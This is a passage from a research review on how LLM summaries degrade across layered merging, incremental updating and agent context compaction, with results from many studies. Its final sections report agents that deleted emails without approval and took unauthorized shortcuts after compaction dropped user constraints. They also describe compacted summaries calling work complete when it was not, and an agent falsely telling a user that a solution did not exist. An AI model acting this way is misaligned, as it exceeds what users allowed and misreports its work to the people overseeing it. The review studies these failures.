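The team offers several possible reasons. They had done little tuning of the large models because of the cost. Labelers agreed less often when the input summaries were incoherent, which made feedback from the upper layers noisier. The mix of training tasks may also have been wrong. Only about a third of them came from the first layer, even though that layer writes 200 of the 224 summaries in a typical tree. Consistent with this, the best full-tree model had become better at the higher layers and worse at the first.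 But the last full-tree model was worse at every layer, which the mix of tasks does not easily explain, and the team could not rule out a programming error or chance.

The experiment is good evidence that a model trained on short passages can also merge summaries of long ones. It does not show that human feedback on the upper layers helps, though recursive oversight depends on that feedback when the whole task is too large for a person to judge.

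### Judging a summary against its immediate input

Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had just read, a design choice that bears directly on the accumulated errors. In the first layer, that text was the book. In higher layers, it was a set of model-written summaries, which labelers did not check against the book.

Suppose a first-layer summary contains the false marriage proposal from *Pride and Prejudice*. A labeler then compares two candidates for the second layer, one that repeats the proposal and one that leaves it out. Judged against the input, the first is accurate and the second omits a major event, so the labeler should prefer the first. A third candidate that correctly restored the dance would count as inaccurate, so the feedback at this step trains the model to preserve the error.

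Labelers at higher layers also can't penalize a first-layer summary for an omission, even if it drops the clue on which the plot depends. The damage to later summaries doesn't affect the first layer's training either, because the experiment treated each summary as a separate task and passed no reward or penalty from one to another.

Wu and colleagues say they made this choice because the alternative required more text than their models could take in, and because it would have complicated the software and made the labelers' work harder. The input limit was decisive at the time. A second-layer summary covers about ten pieces, or 6,000 tokens of the book, and a third-layer summary covers about 40,000, but the models could take in only 2,048. Current models can take in a whole novel at once, so this limit is largely gone.

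The labelers' time is a more lasting problem. They usually finished a whole task in 10 to 15 minutes. At 2.5 minutes per piece of text, checking a second-layer summary against the book would take about 25 minutes of reading, and a third-layer summary nearly three hours.

As a remedy, the team proposed that labelers and the model treat every summary as a summary of the underlying part of the book, using the lower-layer summaries as an aid and consulting the original when necessary. Feedback on the final summary would then reflect how well it summarized the book. The team expected this to help most when the input was contradictory or confusing, especially if labelers could also ask a model questions about the text.

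That would probably catch some inherited errors, but only those that make a labeler suspicious. The marriage proposal reads smoothly and fits a Jane Austen novel, and a missing clue leaves nothing in the summary to question. Checking randomly chosen summaries against the book would find errors of both kinds, but it would take up the reading time that the tree was meant to save.

### Training on the result of the whole chain

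Later researchers penalized inherited errors in another way. They ran the chain to the end, tested whether the result was useful, and used that test to train the model that wrote the earlier summaries.

In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to summarize by incremental updating. The model reads a document in chunks of 5,000 tokens and rewrites a 1,024-token memory after each one, with access to the question throughout. A program then checks the final answer, and training applies the result equally to every rewrite. The larger of their two models answered 80 percent of questions correctly on documents of 7,000 tokens and 71 percent on documents of 3.5 million, which require about 700 rewrites. Without this training, accuracy fell substantially as documents grew longer.

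If every rewrite carried the same risk of losing needed facts, that decline would mean each one preserved them about 99.98 percent of the time. Accuracy also held up when one key fact was at the very beginning of the document and another at the very end. But the model was given the question from the start and could use it to identify relevant facts, whereas a summarizer of a mystery novel has to identify clues without a question to guide it.

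In their experiment with scientific papers, Jeong and colleagues compared several kinds of training for a model that did not know the questions. These are the scores on the questions that drew on several sections of a paper:

| Training | Score on the questions |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Imitating good summaries | 39% |
| Imitating the best-looking of eight candidates at each step | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning on the final answers only | 54% |
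| Reinforcement learning on the final answers and on signals at each step | 66% |

About 12 percent of the claims in the final summaries from the model trained by imitation contradicted the paper, compared with 0.5 percent for the untrained model. The researchers attribute this to errors that compounded over as many as 25 updates. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate at each step also failed, even though the score took the eventual answers into account.

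Feedback from the end of the chain also has a weakness, which appeared when the same researchers trained a model to keep notes on a user during a conversation. When they rewarded only the accuracy of the final notes, those notes scored nearly as well as the full method's, at 8.8 against 9.0 out of 10. But an assistant that relied on the notes during the conversation satisfied simulated users less than one with no notes, by 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. Mistakes in the notes partway through the conversation had misled it, even if the notes were right by the end. Someone who reads a long-running agent's intermediate summaries would face the same risk. The full method avoided this harm, but its notes raised user satisfaction by only 0.05 points compared with no notes.

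The full method's reward for staying close to the input can fail to penalize an inherited error, just as the book project's labelers could miss one. Only the reward tied to the final answers, or to the user's true state, creates an incentive to remove it.

Agents that compact their own history can ultimately be judged by whether they complete the task. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents this way in *CompactionRL*, with one reward for both actions and summaries. They left out a separate score for summary quality because it might not reflect which details the agent needs to continue. To isolate the effect of training the summaries, they also trained agents only on their actions, while the agents still compacted their history.

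Training the summaries as well raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, from 12.4 to 20.2 percent for the smaller model and from 21.7 to 26.2 percent for the larger. The gains on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, were 1.5 and 1.9 points, small enough that variation between runs could account for much of them. The larger model's summaries grew longer and more detailed when they were part of the training, and shorter when they were not. The developers of GLM-5.2, a large open model, have used the method in its training.

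The summaries still had faults. A model graded them on a scale from 0 to 5, and they averaged 3.52, compared with 3.30 for summaries by an agent trained without compaction. The weaker summaries often gave the wrong cause for a failure, presented a temporary debugging change as the final solution, or described the work as complete because tests had passed, even though a stated requirement was still unmet.

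All three methods need a final result that a program or another model can score, such as an answer that can be checked against a key or code that can be run against tests. The hospital director's half-page has no key or tests, so someone would have to read the audit to judge it, or at least to write questions about it.

Without such a test, training has to reward some property of the summary itself. *SUMONE* (2026) compares two rewards for a small summarizing model: another model's rating of the summary, and how well a model can reconstruct the input from the summary. Reconstruction gave better results at similar lengths, probably because it depends on specific information and not on a general impression of quality. But if the input is already a summary, reconstruction also rewards the model for keeping the input's errors.

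## Checking long summaries against the source, claim by claim

When a summary has no test or answer key, someone has to compare it with the source. Researchers usually do this in three steps:

1. A person or a model splits the summary into single claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, with names in place of pronouns.
2. Someone who has read the source labels each claim as supported or not, and quotes the passage that settles it.
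3. The same reader separately notes what the summary should have included.

Step 2 is expensive for a whole novel, and two early studies of book summaries found different ways around the cost.

### Errors visible without the book

In *BooookScore* (2023), Chang, Lo and colleagues did without the source altogether. They had GPT-4 summarize 100 recently published books, once by hierarchical merging and once by incremental updating. Four proofreaders read only the summaries, marked every passage that confused them and wrote down the question it raised. One summary mentioned a mysterious man who introduces the hero to a doctrine, and the proofreader asked who the man was. The researchers sorted the 1,193 marked passages into eight types of error:

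| Errors per 100 sentences | Incremental updating | Hierarchical merging |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail about a person, object or place | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Missing detail about an event | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Missing reason or motive | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Abrupt jump in time or viewpoint | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Repetition | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Detail that doesn't matter to the plot | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Inconsistency | 1.0 | 1.0 |
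| Language | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The three kinds of missing detail make up about two-thirds of the errors under incremental updating and more than half under merging. Merging did better on every error type except inconsistency, where it was worse (1.03 against 0.97) by too little to mean much.

A reader can notice these omissions only when the summary mentions something without explaining it. If it had left out the mysterious man entirely, nobody would have marked anything. This may also exaggerate the advantage of merging, because a summary that mentions more people and events has more of them to leave unexplained. In a separate comparison, the proofreaders preferred the incremental summaries for level of detail 83 percent of the time. They preferred the merged summaries overall, but only by 54 to 44 percent.

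Chang and colleagues then had GPT-4 look for the same errors and scored each summary by its share of error-free sentences, which let them test different piece sizes. With Claude 2 and incremental updating, increasing the piece size from 2,048 to 88,000 tokens raised the score from 78.6 to 90.9. For a book of average length in their collection, the larger pieces reduce the number of rewrites from about 92 to two. With merging, the score hardly changed (91.1 and 90.3).

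A summary can score high and still be inaccurate or incomplete. Claude 2's large-piece summary of *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of one family, left out the entire first generation and named the wrong mother for one character.

### Readers who knew the books

For *FABLES* (2024), Kim, Chang and colleagues chose 26 works of fiction published in 2023 or 2024, too recent for the models to have seen much about them in training, and hired 14 people who had already read the books for pleasure. Five models summarized each book by hierarchical merging, and GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers labeled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and commented on each summary as a whole. Checking five summaries of one book took about 11 hours. The total cost was $5,200, or $40 per summary, not including any pay for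 reading the books.

| Summarizer | Tokens per piece | Faithful claims | Partly supported | Unfaithful claims | Summaries criticized for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 16% | 5% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 12% | 8% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 13% | 11% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 17% | 11% | 65% |

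Only five of the 130 summaries had every claim rated "faithful". Most of the unfaithful claims concerned events or the state of a character or relationship. In about half of the cases that Kim and colleagues classified, no passage directly contradicted the claim, so the reader had to infer the error from the story. Invented events are also hard to refute. In one summary, a dead writer's mother confronts the woman who sold the writer's manuscript. The book has no such scene, but no single passage proves its absence, so only someone who knows the whole book can reject the claim with confidence.

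If partly supported claims counted as faithful, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo would no longer share second place, because GPT-4 would score 94 percent and GPT-4 Turbo 90 percent. Later studies differ on how much inference to allow. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs a judging model to reject any sentence that goes beyond what the source directly supports or trivially implies, and to reject it when in doubt. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) instructs its judging model to accept reasonable conclusions and clearly implied information. A sentence about a character's unspoken jealousy could easily fail the first test and pass the second. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) gives such sentences a separate label, "ambiguous". Faithfulness percentages from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

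### Model quality or number of layers

The average book in Kim and colleagues' collection had about 121,000 tokens. Claude 3 Opus could usually read the whole book at once, so it needed little or no merging. A model that read the book in pieces of 2,048 tokens had to summarize about 60 pieces and then merge the summaries. The ranking therefore doesn't separate the quality of the model from the number of layers, and Opus's lead could come from either.

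The other models help somewhat to separate the two. GPT-4, with its small pieces, matched GPT-4 Turbo in faithfulness, though GPT-4 Turbo's pieces were almost 50 times as large, and readers criticized GPT-4's summaries less often for omissions. If the number of layers were the main cause of unfaithful claims, GPT-4 should have done clearly worse. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ and GPT-4 Turbo might have done even worse with small pieces. Among the three models that used pieces of 2,048 tokens, faithfulness ranged from 69 to 78 percent, so the choice of model alone can make a difference of nearly ten points.

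Reading books in large pieces seemed to help models keep events in order. Readers criticized the chronology in about a third of the summaries by Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 46 to 62 percent for the other three models. But large pieces also created a new problem. The summaries gave too much weight to the ends of books and too little to the beginnings, whereas a model that reads a book in small pieces has to write something about each one, including the first. This problem affected at least 20 percent of Opus's summaries and 8 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's.

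### Deciding what a summary should have included

The omission figures in the table come from the readers' general comments. Readers reported missing key events in 33 to 65 percent of summaries, depending on the model. A summary that left out one subplot counts the same as one that left out ten, and a reader who forgot to mention an omission can lower the figure. Calculating coverage would require a list of what matters in each book.

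Later researchers have had models write such lists. In *BookAsSumQA* (2025), Miyazato, Wei and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to extract the relationships between characters, events and ideas from 30 books, and turned the most important ones into questions. A model then answered the questions from summaries of at most 300 tokens. Merging scored slightly higher than incremental updating with both small models they tested. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, the word overlap between the answers and the reference answers was 22.5 against 21.9, on a scale of 100. Scores for merged summaries fell from 25.7 for short books to 20.5 for the longest, but every summary had the same length limit, so longer books also had to be compressed more.

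A weakness of such lists is that they are also built in layers. GPT-4o-mini read each book in chunks of 1,200 characters. For the rate-distortion study, Gong and colleagues had GPT-5.2 summarize segments of at most 200 words, merged the results, and wrote the questions from the merged structure. Both methods can miss a point that emerges only across many chapters, and a summarizer that misses the same point is not penalized.

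### Why automatic checkers failed

Kim and colleagues tested whether models could replace the $40 human check, using seven of the books. Readers had labeled 654 of the claims faithful and 69 unfaithful. A checker that approved every claim would be right 90 percent of the time but catch none of the unfaithful ones, so the researchers scored the unfaithful claims separately, using F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged claims that are unfaithful) and recall (the share of unfaithful claims the checker catches).

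Claude 3 Opus, given the entire book, was the best checker, scoring 58.2 out of 100. A checker that caught 40 of the 69 false claims and raised 29 false alarms would score about the same. GPT-4 Turbo scored 38.6 with the entire book and 24.9 with only the five passages that a search program found most similar to the claim.

Search works badly here because a false claim may have no matching passage, as with the confrontation that never happens. Broad claims can depend on too much text, and one reader remarked that the evidence for some of them was practically the whole book. Even checking claims against the quotations that readers had chosen as evidence gave a score of only 25.9, probably because short extracts mean little without their context. When Opus had the entire book, its most common mistakes involved information outside the story itself, appeals to common sense, and confusion between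 characters.

*One Thousand and One Pairs*, also from 2024, used a more controlled test. Readers of 67 recent novels wrote 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false, and a model got credit for a pair only if it judged both claims correctly. Random guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right. The best model, GPT-4o, got 55.8 percent right, while human readers found the task easy.

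### Checkers in 2025 and 2026

Newer models are better checkers. *LongNovel* (2026), by researchers from East China Normal University, the video company iQIYI and other institutions, tested how well models check summaries of Chinese and English texts of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Half of the 600 test summaries contained errors, some made naturally by models and some planted. Models judged whether each summary as a whole was sound. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on sound and faulty summaries, so guessing gives 0.5.

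At 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-v4-flash scored 0.83, GPT-5.2-chat 0.74 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.67. DeepSeek scored slightly higher than it had at 16,000 tokens, while Claude's score fell from 0.76. Only 100 summaries were this long, and the 95 percent confidence interval for DeepSeek's score is 0.75 to 0.90. A vote among the three models did no better than DeepSeek alone.

When errors are rare, most of the alarms from a checker with a balanced accuracy of 0.83 can be false. Suppose a checker correctly classified 83% of Kim and colleagues' 69 unfaithful claims and 83% of their 654 faithful ones. It would catch 57 unfaithful claims but also flag 111 faithful ones, so two-thirds of its alarms would be wrong. Its F1 would be about 48, lower than Opus achieved in 2024. The two tests are too different to rank the models by this calculation, but it shows that a checker must become more accurate as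 summaries improve, or people will spend most of their time on false alarms.

*LongNovel* describes how the models went wrong. Some flagged harmless paraphrases or missing minor details as errors. Some reported an error but offered a "correction" identical to the original sentence, and others wrote a new summary instead of checking the one they had.

Splitting the work into smaller checks had mixed results. In one version, the checker compared short segments of the summary with matching passages and approved the summary only if every segment passed. GPT-5.2-chat gained a point or two, but the older DeepSeek-v3 fell from 0.68 to 0.51 at 64,000 tokens. If a checker wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound segments, and its errors are independent, a sound summary with 20 segments passes under this rule only 36 percent of the time.

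Training raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.48 to 0.76 at 100,000 tokens, level with GPT-5.2-chat. However, the researchers made the training examples the same way as the test, so some of the gain may come from recognizing the style of planted errors. *CLIPPER* (2025) also trains checkers on artificial pairs of true and false claims about books, and notes that the claims human readers wrote for *One Thousand and One Pairs* are much harder to verify.

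Claims are easier to check against short sources with plain facts. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) had models judge statements about his own biography, and the best reached an F1 of 93. An agent's log is probably harder to check against than a biography but easier than a novel. A claim that 38 of 40 tests passed can be checked against one line of the log, but checking whether the agent fixed the cause of a failure may take as much inference as checking a claim about a plot.

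People can also help the checker by marking errors in example summaries. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) describes a judge that is given a few of these marked summaries before it checks a new summary of the same source. It agreed with human labels much better than a judge without such examples or a detector trained to find these errors. But someone must read each source to mark the examples, so the method saves labour only when many summaries share one source, as they do when a company compares models.

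Weak checkers also make newer summarizers harder to judge. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often their summaries contain unsupported claims, has introduced a harder set of articles for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The original ranking relied on a trained detector, and the FaithJudge researchers say such detectors struggle with difficult cases. A low error rate in such a ranking can mean that the summaries are good or that the detector missed their errors.

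### Whether long context windows replace merging

Merging is no longer necessary for a single novel, but it is less clear whether reading everything at once gives a better summary. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compares summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text of 25 famous books with summaries they wrote from memory. The summaries from the full text were usually better, but for several works, including *Ulysses* and *Hamlet*, the ones from memory were often better. Length can't fully explain this, because *Hamlet* is short. Evidently, a model doesn't always make good use of the text in its input.

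Ou and Lapata (2025) offer a more direct comparison in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*. They had Llama 3.1 summarize, in one pass, as much of each text as fit in its 128,000-token window. They also had it summarize the full text in 8,000-token pieces and merge the results. They compared both summaries with one written by an expert. For 194 recent books, the larger Llama model's merged summaries contained 33 percent of the expert's facts, and its single-pass summaries contained 26 percent. For 151 sets of US court documents, the figures were 42 and 37 percent.

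Truncation explains part of this gap, since the average book ran about 4 percent over the limit and the average court file 22 percent. Truncating a novel also removes its ending. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models may handle long inputs better. Still, the result agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that large pieces did not reliably reduce omissions.

Much AI output is too long to summarize in one pass. The agents' work on Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, would fill 3,000 context windows of 2 million tokens each, so any summary of the whole would need several layers.

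### Returning to the source during merging

Ou and Lapata mainly aimed to repair merging by giving the upper layers parts of the original text. They chose these passages in three ways: a separate program trained for the task extracted important sentences, a search program looked for passages that resembled the intermediate summary, or the model cited numbered passages as it wrote. With each method, they tried replacing the intermediate summaries with the passages, and also tried keeping both and instructing the model to use the passages only for proofreading.

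The table gives the results for the larger Llama model. Precision is the share of the summary's facts that the expert's summary supports, and recall is the share of the expert's facts that the summary contains.

| Method | Books: precision | Books: recall | Court files: precision | Court files: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain merging | 59.4 | 32.7 | 57.5 | 41.5 |
| Summaries plus extracted sentences | 57.2 | 37.9 | 57.8 | 43.7 |
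| Summaries plus search results | 60.6 | 34.9 | 57.1 | 44.1 |
| Summaries plus cited passages | 52.7 | 33.3 | 54.6 | 41.0 |
| Extracted sentences alone | 45.1 | 15.9 | 50.6 | 36.9 |
| Search results alone | 40.7 | 18.5 | 57.1 | 35.6 |
| Cited passages alone | 21.5 | 22.1 | 46.7 | 35.9 |

Two of the six variants beat plain merging on combined precision and recall, and the other four did worse on both collections. Replacing the summaries with selected passages was especially harmful for books. The passages tended to cover a single scene or a stretch of casual dialogue, where a summary of the same length would have covered several events.

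The two successful variants mostly improved recall, plausibly because extracted sentences come straight from the source and can restore something the first summary left out. Precision hardly changed, even though the passages were included to correct errors. However, precision is a poor measure of accuracy in this test, because a true statement counts against the summary if the expert chose not to include it.

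Ou and Lapata checked the claims in the summaries of one novel against the book itself. When merging used extracted sentences as support, 73 percent of the claims were correct, compared with 59 percent for plain merging and 49 percent for extracted sentences alone. One book is weak evidence, but the methods ranked in the same order when compared against the experts' summaries.

Automatic scores that compare a summary directly with the source ranked the methods very differently. One of them, AlignScore, rated the larger model's book summaries highest when they were made from cited passages alone, at 78 compared with 58 for plain merging. Yet this was one of the worst methods, and only about a fifth of the facts in those summaries appeared in the experts' summaries. Text assembled from the source's own sentences easily matches the source, whether or not it is a good summary.

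### Links from each sentence to its source

A simpler repair is to leave the summary's text unchanged and add a link beside each sentence to the relevant source passage. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* reports that annotators spent more time finding that passage than on any other part of the work, so links can save much of the time needed to check a summary. Sumers and colleagues' misuse monitor uses citations in the same way.

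Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TreeReader*, built such links into a program for reading scientific papers. For every paragraph, GPT-4o writes two to five key points and copies out the text that supports each one. The program then summarizes the paragraphs' key points into key points for the section, and so on up the tree. A reader who moves the cursor to the end of a point sees its source, which may be another summary if the point is above the paragraph level. The reader then has to go further down the tree to reach the paper's text.

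Five graduate students tried the program and an ordinary PDF reader on two papers. They found the program useful for skimming, but some had trouble finding specific details, and they did not rate their own performance higher with it. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the links helped anyone catch a false summary.

Links have two limits. The model that writes the summary also chooses the links, and Ou and Lapata found it hard to get accurate citations from Llama. Some claims also have no single passage to link to. Kim and colleagues' readers had the whole book but could cite no evidence for or against 107 of the 3,158 claims.

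## What repeated rewriting does to a text

Some researchers measure a text after every rewrite, because checking only the final summary against its source shows what is wrong but not which rewrite caused it. The method comes from research on human memory. In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described chains of people who each retold a story from the previous person's version.

### Drift in tone and length

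In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) replaced the human players with language models. Each chain began with a human-written text, such as a scientific abstract, and ran for 50 generations. In each generation, a fresh run of the same model received only the previous output. Its task was to rephrase the text without changing the meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it, depending on the chain. After each generation, software measured the text's length, reading difficulty, positivity, and toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it was).

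Texts that started far apart tended to become more alike. Perez and colleagues call the value that chains converge on an attractor, and they estimate it with a straight line that predicts a text's final value from its initial one. Suppose the line for length is final = 300 + 0.4 × initial. A text of 1,000 characters would end at 700, one of 200 would end at 380, and one of 500 would stay at 500, which is the attractor. A flatter line means stronger convergence, and with a slope of 0, every text would end at the same length.

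The pull was stronger when instructions were looser, and stronger for toxicity than for length. Texts after many generations often differed significantly from those after the first, so testing a single rewrite would have missed part of the effect. If summaries behave the same way, repeated summarization could gradually tone down an urgent warning in an agent's log, even if each version looked acceptable beside the one before.

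These measures do not show whether a text is still true.

### Facts over a hundred translations

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tracked facts. They had small open models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, 100 times in a row. The texts came from books, film scripts and BBC news. In one chain, Llama 3.1 8B translated a news sentence into Thai and back:

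| Round | The story | What the 50,000 refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A lorry driver pays a fine because slabs fell off his vehicle on a bend and wrecked a passing car | The value of the car, in pounds |
| 2 | A lorry driver pays a fine because a stone slab fell off his vehicle and damaged a passing car | The most the car could be worth, in pounds |
| 10 | A bus pays a fine because a large rock fell off it and forced passing cars off the road | The fine, in dollars |
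| 50 | A bus receives compensation because a large rock hit it and caused an explosion | The compensation, in dollars |
| 100 | A small car receives compensation because a large rock hit it and caused an explosion | The compensation, in dollars |

The figure of 50,000 stayed in the text through all 100 rounds, but by round 10 it no longer referred to the car. A reader who checked only whether the number appeared in the original would find it there. Each version is also a fluent sentence, with no sign of an error.

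To measure the loss of facts, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet split each version into single statements and check them against the original text. The rate of loss depended heavily on the language. It was lowest with French, German and Dutch, which share an alphabet and much vocabulary with English, and highest with Thai. On news articles, the average rate was four to six times as high with Thai as with French, though the margins of error were wide. Mistral 7B lost facts roughly twice as fast as Llama.

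Different models may write different layers of a real system, so the researchers also tested chains that switched at random between Llama and Mistral. The mixed chain did slightly worse than either model alone with French but fell between the two with Thai, which suggests that adding a better model to a chain can help as well as harm. Using stricter prompts or controlling the temperature (the setting for how random a model's word choices are) slowed the decay but did not stop it.

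### How much depends on the instruction

The prompt can strongly affect such results. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of studies that simulate human groups with language models, includes a rerun of another telephone experiment, in which 15 agents passed on a message in their own words. The original prompt told them to do so "as accurately as possible". When the researchers deleted that phrase, the meaning drifted significantly faster. A third version told agents to be as inaccurate as possible. Drift in that version did not differ significantly from drift in the version with the phrase deleted, but the result was close enough to the usual cutoff that the two may well differ.

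One reason to be careful about applying these translation results to summarizing is that prompts for summaries often have a different goal, such as brevity or usefulness for the next step. Another is that a translation should keep everything, while a summary must leave out most of its source. Translation chains can show how facts become distorted when a model tries to keep them, but not how a model chooses what to omit.

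The rates of decay probably don't transfer either. The models were small and are now old, and the texts were very short. A hundred rounds is far more than the three or four rewrites in a merging tree, though incrementally updating a summary of a long book can take even more. A running summary also has to fit in new material at every step, which a translation chain does not.

### Rules that vanish from an agent's notes

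Context compaction makes repeated summarizing routine for agents. On a long job, an agent may compact its history a dozen times or more, each time summarizing the previous summary and the work done since. The formal results on compaction cover only a single round, so the effect of repetition has to be measured by experiment.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) followed three rules through such chains. The agents worked on ProgramBench, a set of tasks in which an agent rebuilds an existing program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The first message forbids the agent to copy the original program or use the internet, and requires its code to be original. After the first compaction, the agent has these rules only if its own summary repeats them.

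Claude Sonnet 5 read each summary separately and judged whether each rule was still there. One of the researchers labeled 110 summaries without seeing the model's judgments, and the two agreed closely. In 16 of their 21 disagreements, the model counted a rule as kept and the researcher counted it as missing, so the published losses are, if anything, slightly too low.

On average, the first summary had already dropped 0.92 of the three rules. The tenth lacked 1.93, the fifteenth 2.41 and the thirtieth 2.65. Once a rule is gone, nothing in the agent's context states it again. The models differed greatly:

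| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

The first summary lost 31 percent of the rules, and each of the next nine lost about 7 percent of what remained, so the loss does not compound at a constant rate. The averages also mix models that compact at different rates. At the earliest compaction setting in the study, 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times. The later averages therefore come mostly from the models that drop the most rules, and the rise probably overstates how much any one model's summaries deteriorate.

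The agents' scores hardly reflected the loss. When Salle and colleagues varied the start of compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with early compaction on one of the three benchmarks, where agents reproduce research papers. It scored about 0.60 with late compaction and 0.38 with the earliest. The researchers attribute the mostly stable scores to the fact that an agent's code stays on disk, where the agent can reread it, while the rules exist only in the conversation.

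Saving the full history to a file and telling the agent where to find it also didn't improve scores over ordinary summaries. On the research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

Salle and colleagues used a model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary dropped 19 percent of them, or 24.5 percent when a second model judged the summaries. Summaries dropped only 6 percent of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 36 percent of instructions on how to work and 37 percent of exclusions, such as a file the agent must not touch.

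### Why prohibitions go first

A progress report mostly covers what the agent has done and what it should do next. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Missing Boundary* that a prohibition is neither, so a summary can omit it and still seem coherent. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without knowing that the internet is off limits, but it may do so incorrectly.

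In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling a model to keep side constraints is enough to make it keep them. Side constraints are instructions that govern how an agent carries out a task without changing its goal, such as "show me the draft before sending anything". They placed one constraint at the start of a long history, usually about 100,000 tokens, had a model compact the history, and checked whether the summary still contained the constraint.

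One of the prompts they used, Anthropic's standard compaction prompt, lists "the state, next steps, learnings etc." as things to include but doesn't mention constraints. When the researchers added an instruction to preserve every constraint that should govern future responses, the share of constraints that survived on long chat histories rose from 1.3 to 24.8 percent with one open model, gpt-oss-120b, and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent with another, Qwen3-30B. So the prompt explains part of the loss, but both models still lost more than 60 percent of the constraints even with the instruction. In their prompt, Salle and colleagues had also asked for constraints that should persist.

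Much of the remaining difficulty seems to be finding one sentence in a very long text. Summaries hardly grew with their input. On histories of tool use, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 530 tokens for a 10,000-token history and about 630 for a 100,000-token one. Up to 90 percent of constraints survived summarization of the shorter histories, but no open model kept more than 36 percent for the longer ones. Compacting earlier would therefore preserve more constraints at each step but require more steps.

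A constraint's position also affected whether it survived. With the best open setup on the tool-use histories, a constraint in the first message survived 36 percent of the time, one in the middle 57 percent, and one in the last message before compaction 80 percent. This is a problem for users who state their ground rules at the start. Calling the constraint important or repeating it helped somewhat, but repeating it more than about ten times added little.

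A different design worked much better, keeping 90 to 95 percent of the constraints. A small model read only the user's messages, one at a time, and copied any lasting constraint into a separate list, which the software then attached to the summary. The list should survive further compactions because no later model has to rewrite it, but the experiment covered only one compaction.

Compaction methods without this list kept an average of 17 percent of constraints, but results varied widely. Two of the methods do not use a language model to write a summary and kept almost nothing. Without them, the average would be about 23 percent. GPT-5.4-mini, with a prompt that has a heading for constraints, kept 98 percent on research tasks and 7 percent on chats. The chats were an unusually hard test because the researchers built each history by joining more than a hundred separate conversations.

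They also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, and no method kept more than 29 percent of them. In the real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied, 81 percent of constraints survived, but those sessions came from different models and many of the constraints described features. Survival rates evidently depend on the model and the material, but both studies found that instructions on how to work were among the most likely to be lost.

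### When a missing rule leads to a wrong action

Wang and colleagues also examined what an agent does after it loses a constraint. In February 2026, a director of AI alignment at Meta had reported that an agent deleted emails from her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. In the researchers' version, a user asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had lost the constraint in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with violations. In the other two, the summary still contained the constraint.

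Ying and colleagues tested agents on simulated workplace tasks that offered an unauthorized shortcut. The agents overstepped their limits in 87 percent of runs when the researchers deliberately left those limits out of the summary, and in none when the summary kept them.

Evidence from agents that wrote their own summaries on longer tasks is weaker. In Salle and colleagues' ProgramBench runs, an agent broke a given rule before the next compaction in 0.6 percent of cases when its summary lacked the rule and 0.3 percent when the summary included it. There were only 26 violations, so the difference could be due to chance. A lost rule causes harm only if the agent later has an opportunity to break it, and Ying and colleagues built that opportunity into every run they compared.

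### What reaches the person who reads the report

When an agent finishes a long job, it usually writes its closing report from a compacted history, so the report has the same gaps as that history. The agent can reread its files to describe what it built, but the files may not record which methods the user ruled out or which approaches the agent rejected. If the summaries dropped an instruction not to touch a certain folder and the agent changed files there, it has no reason to mention the violation, and the report may seem complete to the user.

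A false statement can reach the user in the same way. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a coding agent whose user, played by another model, wanted to copy terminal text without stray spaces and line breaks. In its reasoning, the agent found a way to hook into the program's own copy function and decided to use it, but compaction occurred before it had written any of that code. The agent then built a workaround and told the user that no such hook existed.

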